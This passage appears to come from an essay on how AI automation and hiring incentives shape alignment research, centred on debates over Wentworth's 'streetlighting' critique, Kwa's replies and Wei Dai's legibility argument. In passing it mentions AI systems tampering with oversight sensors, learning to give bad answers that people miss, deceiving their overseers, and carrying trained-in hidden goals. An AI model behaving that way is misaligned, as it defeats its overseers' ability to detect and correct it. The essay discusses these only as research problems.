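Experiments may also take up an even larger share of the field, because their results are the easiest to check. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, that alignment has far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them. If so, researchers will run more experiments as experiments get cheaper. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

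More experiments don't necessarily mean more jobs for experimenters. If agents reduce the human time per experiment by 80%, the number of experiments must rise fivefold to keep the same number of people busy.

The work that is easiest to automate may not be the work that alignment most needs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment includes important tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could leave a lab confident that a dangerous system was safe. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because a benchmark can catch mistakes that a human judge would miss.

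That choice was sensible for one study, but if every lab makes it, researchers will use most of their cheap new labour on failures that already have benchmarks. If the most dangerous failures are ones nobody can yet measure, this would be streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on. Incentives would have caused the shift, even if each lab privately thought the unmeasured problems were worse.

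The remaining prediction is that theory will become easier to produce too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by a model it hasn't released. They cover 372 groups of related results, including some in theoretical computer science, which alignment theorists use. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the average solution took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and hasn't said which ones they failed to solve. If each group of results settles one problem, the agents solved about 9%.

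Even that success rate would be very useful to a theorist. At three hours per result, she could have a model attempt dozens of conjectures that she would never have time to try herself. She would still need to know which proofs were right.

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At release, 127 of the 372 problems had one. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%, so people still had to check more than half. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the papers in number theory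 and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If this is typical, theorists will save time finding proofs but spend some of it understanding them.

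Writing everything in Lean would solve part of the problem, but it can be a huge job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

A more basic difficulty is that OpenAI's model worked on questions that somebody had already stated precisely. A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition of "goal", but it can't check that the definition captures what worries people about powerful AI systems. Much of the work in agent foundations is looking for definitions that do. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning and the Alignment Research Center's attempts to predict a network's behaviour are closer to ordinary mathematics, so automated proofs would probably help them sooner. In the rest of theory, such proofs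 might help mostly by quickly showing that a proposed definition has absurd consequences.

The release could also affect who is willing to work on alignment. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, thinks it wiped out the whole research programmes of some young mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. A mathematician in that position gives up less by changing subject, and may prefer a subject whose main problems nobody has stated properly yet. There is no evidence so far that mathematicians are moving to alignment for this reason.

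### What employers have changed

The clearest change in hiring is that some selection tests now allow AI tools, including Google DeepMind's engineering interviews and Neel Nanda's project for MATS applicants. Interviewers who allow agents learn less about whether applicants can write a training script unaided and more about whether they can tell an agent what to build and notice when it has built the wrong thing.

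Anthropic used to give applicants for performance engineering jobs a take-home exercise that allowed AI tools. Tristan Hume, who works on making the company's models run faster, reported in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants within the same time limit, and that Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them. Hume had to replace the exercise with strange programming puzzles that look less like the actual job. A lab that tests alignment researchers on well-defined coding tasks will have the same problem.

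These changes should help a mathematician who knows what she wants to test but programs slowly. With an agent, she might do well in an interview she would have failed in 2022. The barrier remains, though, because the labs still want people with technical skills.

Alignment job titles have moved slightly away from engineering. OpenAI advertised for a "Research Engineer, Alignment" in 2025 and a "Researcher, Alignment" in 2026, while Anthropic's "Research Engineer, Alignment Science" became "Research Engineer / Scientist". This is weak evidence, since a lab may advertise several jobs at once or merge two of them, and OpenAI's new job still requires strong engineering skills.

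Nobody has published a count of junior alignment posts over time, so we can't directly check whether openings have fallen, as we might expect if agents were already replacing junior experimenters. The rapid growth of Anthropic's fellowship suggests they haven't, though a fellowship is not a permanent job. Some employers avoid hiring people who need close supervision, but they told MATS this was because they had too few supervisors. The lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement for alignment science also rose between 2024 and 2026, which would be surprising if demand for experimental skill had collapsed.

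Hiring so far gives some support to the prediction that judgement will become scarcer, but only for judgement about experiments. Labs are still recruiting people to run experiments, which is also compatible with further growth in experimental work. The advertisements give no sign that labs want more theorists because proofs have become easier to produce, but nearly all the advertisements appeared before OpenAI released its manuscripts in October.

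## The dispute over Wentworth's account of the field

If employers keep choosing people who can get results from experiments, they may fill the field with people who work on whatever gives results. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations, thinks something like this has already happened. In December 2024 he published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He had hoped that researchers would settle on shared problems and methods and then progress much faster, but he gave up that hope because he thought most of them were streetlighting. The term comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

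Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and sets out to explain how it got that way. He links to essays that argue for the assumption, and apologises to the researchers he is about to criticise. He also grants that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, so a reader can accept his account of how researchers end up on them and still think the work is useful.

### How researchers end up on easy problems

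Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center's problem of getting a model to report things its overseers can't see. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge it more easily. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard and correctly concludes that she is making no progress, so she moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results and continues. Funders keep paying him because they can see he is making progress on something, while his effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure.

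Suppose 100 people start on each agenda, and each funding round retains 80% of the researchers on Bob's agenda, debate, and 40% of those on Alice's, eliciting latent knowledge. After three rounds, 100 × 0.8³ ≈ 51 people remain on debate and 100 × 0.4³ ≈ 6 on eliciting latent knowledge. Debate then has 89% of the remaining researchers, regardless of either agenda's merits. New recruits reduce the imbalance. If 100 newcomers joined each agenda after every round, the numbers would eventually settle at 500 and 167, and debate would have 75% of the researchers.

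These invented numbers don't show whether the field has lost anything. If the people who leave Alice's agenda are the ones without a promising idea, the six who stay may be enough. If they leave because funders won't wait, the person who would have solved the problem may be among the 94 who left. Alice may also be wrong to give up. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* thought Wentworth was far too confident about both agendas, because the known worst-case objections don't rule out a solution that combines several imperfect methods.

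Wentworth thinks labs select theories in a similar way. In another of his stories, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build AGI but needs a safety strategy. Eliezer's theory implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while Paul's, read generously, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and a version even more favorable to racing spreads through his company. The names plainly refer to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, but Wentworth presents the story as hypothetical and offers no evidence about how OpenAI chose its approach.

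A lab like Sam's would be hard to recognise from outside. Its managers might sincerely believe that their experimenters were doing the most useful work, and might change their hiring if they changed their minds. Their hiring would look like an honest judgement about risk, even though commercial interest had shaped it.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers often turn away from hard problems before anyone can reward or reject them. His example is Carol, who also starts working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it, which would hide the problem and leave her unable to tell whether a fix had worked. She wonders whether she could manage without trustworthy sensors, but she can't see how to begin, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

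Carol then finds a justification. She may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she just doesn't ask whether her work helps, because her friends treat it as useful. His account is hard to test. He says that if you argue her out of one justification, she will promptly find another, but a researcher with a good reason to choose the easier problem would behave in much the same way.

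### Why interpretability became popular

Interpretability is a good case for testing what attracts people because it is among the largest parts of the field and its growth has several competing explanations. In a separate discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer suggested that it had become prominent because it could help companies build more capable models. A commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter thought people liked interpretability because they could make progress on it, define a manageable project and find out quickly whether an idea worked.

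This supports the view that experiments attract people by producing results. It also supports Wentworth's model, because quick feedback can attract people to a problem whether or not the problem matters. The same commenter often argues that more people should work on problems with poor feedback, and has described some research directions that could help with superintelligence as "utterly soul grinding" to work on.

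Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought money did play a part, more through researchers' careers than through products. Interpretability gives young people much of the training they need for a well-paid job in ordinary machine learning, so they can try alignment without giving up that option. He also thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind found such people easy to evaluate and expected some of them to move into capabilities work later. Another participant found the first motive plausible but doubted that DeepMind hired interpretability researchers for the second. Someone else suggested that people who already liked machine learning might simply prefer interpretability when they came to alignment.

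A commenter on Wentworth's essay put more of the blame on labs' projects and hiring. Labs run engineering-heavy alignment projects, so they look for very good engineers. These engineers can make quick progress on a problem that someone has already set up without thinking much about which problems would matter for a superintelligent system. The commenter thought that people neglected to ask which problems matter much more often than they flinched from a hard one. On this account, a lab could end up with a team of streetlighters even if none of its staff had ever avoided a hard problem.

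The job advertisements from the three big labs fit that explanation, but they don't rule out Wentworth's. Funders also don't always seem to follow visible results, since MIRI supported theorists for a long time and Coefficient Giving gave Resolution a grant.

Funders could test the selection model with their own records. Before each renewal, outside experts would rate how much the project had produced and, separately, how important its problem was. If the output ratings predicted renewal and the importance ratings added almost nothing to the prediction, Wentworth would be right about selection. To test Habryka's explanation, someone could ask researchers which agenda they think is most useful, then see whether those who work on a different one cite their later job prospects as a reason.

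### Whether easy problems are worth solving

The critics' best argument against Wentworth is that researchers should often choose the easier problem. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is an efficient way to rank problems by how much progress people can expect to make on them. Suppose solving problem A would reduce risk ten times as much as solving problem B, but a researcher has a 1% chance of solving A in a year and a 50% chance of solving B. If solving B reduces risk by one unit, a year spent on A reduces it by 0.1 units on average, and a year spent on B by 0.5.

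That calculation assumes that solving B reduces risk. Wentworth thinks many popular problems are irrelevant to superintelligence, and if B is one of them, a 50% chance of solving it is worth nothing. Kwa agrees that ranking problems by tractability goes wrong when researchers can't also judge relevance. He and Wentworth mainly disagree about how often that happens.

Kwa also defends two of Carol's justifications as ordinary ways to solve problems. Researchers add assumptions to understand a problem, and solve an easier version before they try the full one. This approach has a good record in complicated engineering, although somebody has to tackle the hard version eventually. Kwa doesn't much like relying on future AI systems to do that, but he sees other good reasons to study near-term systems, including the feedback researchers get from them.

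Working directly on the hard parts is also risky, because theorists don't agree on what they are. Kwa points out that the lists of core problems Wentworth links to are all different, and Christiano once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Many of the listed problems are also too vague to work on. For example, Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows what is going on inside a network's "giant inscrutable matrices". This describes a gap in knowledge, but a researcher can do much more with a defined task, such as editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

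If most views of the core problem are wrong, a researcher who bravely sticks to her own may spend years on a dead end. Kwa guesses that this has historically been as big a problem as streetlighting. He thinks alignment researchers once spent about 30% of their time on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, though he asked readers to correct the figure.

He even suspects MIRI of streetlighting. As he understands it, MIRI's leaders believed around 2012 that several problems needed solving, and they worked on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire people for. If he is right, ease of hiring once pushed the field toward theory, and the process Wentworth describes doesn't have to favour experiments.

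Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, shares some of Wentworth's low opinion of current work but objects to dismissing the whole field. He compares Wentworth's complaint to the claim, once made by many experts, that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and that making them bigger was no progress toward real intelligence. Most of those experts eventually had to admit that it was considerable progress.

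Wentworth answered that every field produces a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao replied that this had long been true of AI in general. Researchers looked down on scaling up models because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and an important paper on how models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out. If Gao is right, the popular work in a field can be bad for years while a few people make the important progress. He also thinks it was unclear at the time which work would matter, and that interpretability could still turn out to be a dead end.

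The two then found that they largely agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said that most interpretability work was bad, but that its researchers weren't rewarding each other for the wrong things to the same extent. He thought the work could plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it appeared to have. He mainly criticizes prosaic alignment, which adapts current training methods to make models behave.

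This concession greatly weakens his essay as evidence of a bias toward experiments, because interpretability is a large part of the field's experimental work. Wentworth also says that theorists aren't the only people who make progress on hard problems. So even if he is right about streetlighting, the share of researchers who run experiments is a poor measure of it.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise the Iliad conference, which Wentworth cited as an example of what the field should do, but he found Wentworth's blanket dismissal silly. He considers some popular interpretability methods exciting and research on debate vitally important. He also argues that frightening demonstrations of what models can do probably influence policy much more than deep science does. Such a demonstration could reduce risk even if it brought nobody closer to aligning a superintelligence.

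### Aschenbrenner's case for experiments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, had looked at much the same field in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion about method. Like Wentworth, he thought hardly anyone was working on the central difficulty, which he took to be that people won't be able to supervise superhuman systems reliably. But he estimated that the field had about 300 researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 in machine learning, and complained that many of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to real models.

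Aschenbrenner argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He was therefore sceptical of MIRI's abstract work and of the Alignment Research Center's attempt to solve the problem with mathematics. He wanted the best machine-learning researchers to join the field and billion-dollar projects to employ them.

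He didn't want experiments without theory. One paper he admired tested a way to detect whether a model is being honest without relying on people to label its answers. The paper started from a conceptual argument that such a method might keep working when people could no longer check the answers, then tested it on existing models. The labs' main plan was to improve current methods step by step and use early AI systems to help. He thought this might work but called it too unambitious to be the only plan.

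His argument from the history of deep learning is strong for problems where a failed trick shows up in the next test. It is weaker for the problem he cared about most, because people may not notice that a trick has failed if they can't tell whether a superhuman system is behaving well. By 2025 most of the field was experimental, as he had wanted, but that doesn't show that the experiments addressed that problem.

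### When visible results are a guide to value

Whether funders do harm by rewarding visible results depends on which agendas can produce them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all agendas are valuable. If 60% of the valuable agendas and 30% of the worthless ones have results by the next renewal, funders who renew only those agendas will raise the valuable share from 50% to 67%. But if valuable agendas are so hard that only 20% of them have results in time, compared with 60% of the worthless ones, the same rule will cut the valuable share to 25%. Kwa's reply fits the first case better, and Wentworth assumes something like the second.

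Some researchers are trying to make visible results a better guide to progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recommends that each project have a "North Star", which is a meaningful step toward AGI going well, and a proxy task, which is an experiment that measures progress toward that step and keeps researchers from fooling themselves. For instance, a team might try to discover a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Under this approach, researchers may also follow their curiosity, but should limit how long they explore before testing what they have found.

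*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and good scores for long, because they end up working only on the scores. Its example is a type of tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace which part of the activity produced them, and they may include thoughts the model never had. A team that rewarded useful descriptions might keep improving the tool without understanding the model any better.

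A reviewer who found much of *The Field of AI Alignment* insightful objected to Wentworth's assumption that researchers have to confront the main problem directly. The reviewer thinks people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and would prefer the field to aim for deep scientific understanding.

Researchers could get some evidence on this dispute by testing alignment methods from 2022 or 2023 on 2026 models, comparing methods that brought their inventors jobs and citations with ones that attracted little notice. If the rewarded methods held up better, visible results would have been a reasonable guide, at least over a few years. Wentworth proposes a similar standard when he asks whether a piece of work is general enough to remain relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem. But no test on today's models can show which methods will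 work on a system that is better at deceiving people than they are at catching it.

### Wei Dai on problems that leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that even real progress on an important problem could make things worse. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, and Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* also notes his long record in AI safety and decision theory. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system's release until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well allow the release without a solution.

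Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, because it lets companies deploy AGI sooner. Suppose a lab will deploy its system once a legible problem is solved, which will take five years, and nobody there has noticed an illegible problem that will take eight. The lab will deploy three years too early. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in three years, the lab will deploy five years too early.

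A legible problem may not be easy in Wentworth's sense. Everyone can understand why a model shouldn't help a terrorist make a weapon, but guaranteeing that it never will may be very hard. Wentworth worries instead that people sometimes solve a legible problem in a way that makes an illegible one worse. For example, researchers might train a model to stop giving answers that people recognise as bad, and in doing so teach it to give bad answers that people don't recognise.

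Labs' hiring would do the most harm if Dai were right. Managers can advertise only for work on problems they know about, so most well-paid jobs would be on problems that companies were going to solve anyway. A researcher who followed his advice would look for a problem that no lab was hiring for, or try to explain such a problem so that labs would start hiring for it. But Dai adds that once an illegible problem becomes legible, solving it directly may become harmful too, as long as others remain illegible.

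Some readers thought Dai had identified a crux that people in the field seldom state. Others, including a commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, asked for concrete examples. Another reader doubted that leaders would delay deployment even for legible problems. If competition would push a company to deploy a system with a known 20% chance of catastrophe, solving a known problem makes the system safer at launch without bringing the launch forward.

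The history of model releases could help decide this. Dai's argument is strong if labs regularly delay a model because of a safety problem and release it once they have a fix, but his case against legible work mostly fails if they usually release on schedule with the problem unsolved. Experimenters could also accept his distinction and continue their work. One commenter suggested that experimenters already look for problems that labs don't see today but will understand by the time they are about to deploy very powerful systems.

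In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai later listed problems he had tried to explain over the years, including AGI's tendency to concentrate resources and power, the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety precautions, and the likelihood that attack will be easier than defence. Many of the others are philosophical. He felt somewhat hopeless about ever making them all clear to the right people, though future AI advisers might help. Few of these problems call for someone who can train a model, but a mathematician who proves theorems about learning wouldn't obviously be much help either.

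### Whether physicists would do better

Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He blames the field's troubles mainly on student groups in effective altruism, which he believes have been the main way into alignment in recent years. These groups attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, most of whom he thinks lack the skill to see how to start on the hardest problems. He wants people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though they don't need the credential, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says a doctorate in most other technical subjects, including machine learning, no longer gives people comparable general skills.

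Wentworth has tried training people and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. He would also keep new recruits mostly separate from the existing field, so that they reward each other for progress on hard problems. He got the idea partly from Iliad, where most of the people he met seemed to have ways of approaching those problems.

Kwa thinks Wentworth is wrong about recruits, particularly at MATS. Wentworth's Alice and Bob come straight from a mid-ranking computer science course, but Ryan Kidd had pointed out that the typical MATS fellow was by then a physics PhD or an experienced technical professional. In a review a year later, also published with *The Field of AI Alignment*, Kwa still listed this among the essay's verifiable errors. The correction weakens Wentworth's claim that the field lacks people with enough technical skill. It doesn't refute what he says about student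 groups, since a fellow with a physics doctorate may have first heard of alignment at one.

Kwa also concludes that if many physicists already work on alignment and Wentworth still thinks most of the field is streetlighting, recruiting more physicists won't help unless the incentives change. He agrees that publication distorts research, partly because researchers exaggerate how realistic their assumptions are. He would pay researchers more when their results are hard for outsiders to recognise, hold workshops where they can present such results, and reward people who at least try to make plans that would work for superintelligence. These changes could also help theorists who can't get their work into machine-learning conferences.

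A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* questioned whether the field mainly lacked technical skill. They thought a new field needs people who can invent concepts and stay confused for a long time, as Einstein did for about ten years while developing one of his theories. Wentworth replied that he had chosen physicists less for their raw intelligence than for how much applied mathematics they know, which lets them try methods from one subject on another. Someone else pointed out that if good work can go years without visible progress, funders have no obvious way to decide whom to support.

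Physicists can also usually check their ideas against experiments. A self-described outsider to the field argued that people reason badly through long abstract arguments when they don't regularly test them against reality, and that theorists in agent foundations have little way to tell whether their mathematics will ever be useful. A physicist who moved into that work would lose the feedback that had helped her correct mistakes in her earlier research.

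Recruiting them may also be harder than Wentworth suggests. One physics doctoral student replied that he would happily work as an underpaid assistant to someone with an ambitious theory, but the only route he knew was to apply to MATS, where he feared he would end up streetlighting.

Richard Ngo's explanation depends less on recruits' ability. According to a summary in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo thinks sciences advance by developing new concepts that gradually fit together, and that many alignment researchers failed to recognise this. He thinks this was one of several mistakes that left the field's own way of thinking unable to compete with machine learning's for recruits. A commenter on his retrospective, *What just happened?*, thought he gave too little weight to how bad people are at strategy in general, and pointed out that MIRI had once planned to build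 a self-improving AI with a small team that might include just one philosopher.

Training programmes already have much of the data they need to test Wentworth's proposal. They could compare fellows who have a physics doctorate with otherwise similar fellows and see what each group is working on five years later. Experts who didn't know the researchers' backgrounds would judge how much progress each had made on a hard problem. If the physicists had drifted toward the same agendas as everyone else, Kwa's explanation would look better than Wentworth's. If the physicists had done better, it would still be unclear whether they needed a separate community to do so. To find out, a funder would have to support some physicists in a group of their own and others inside existing organisations, then wait several years before judging either.
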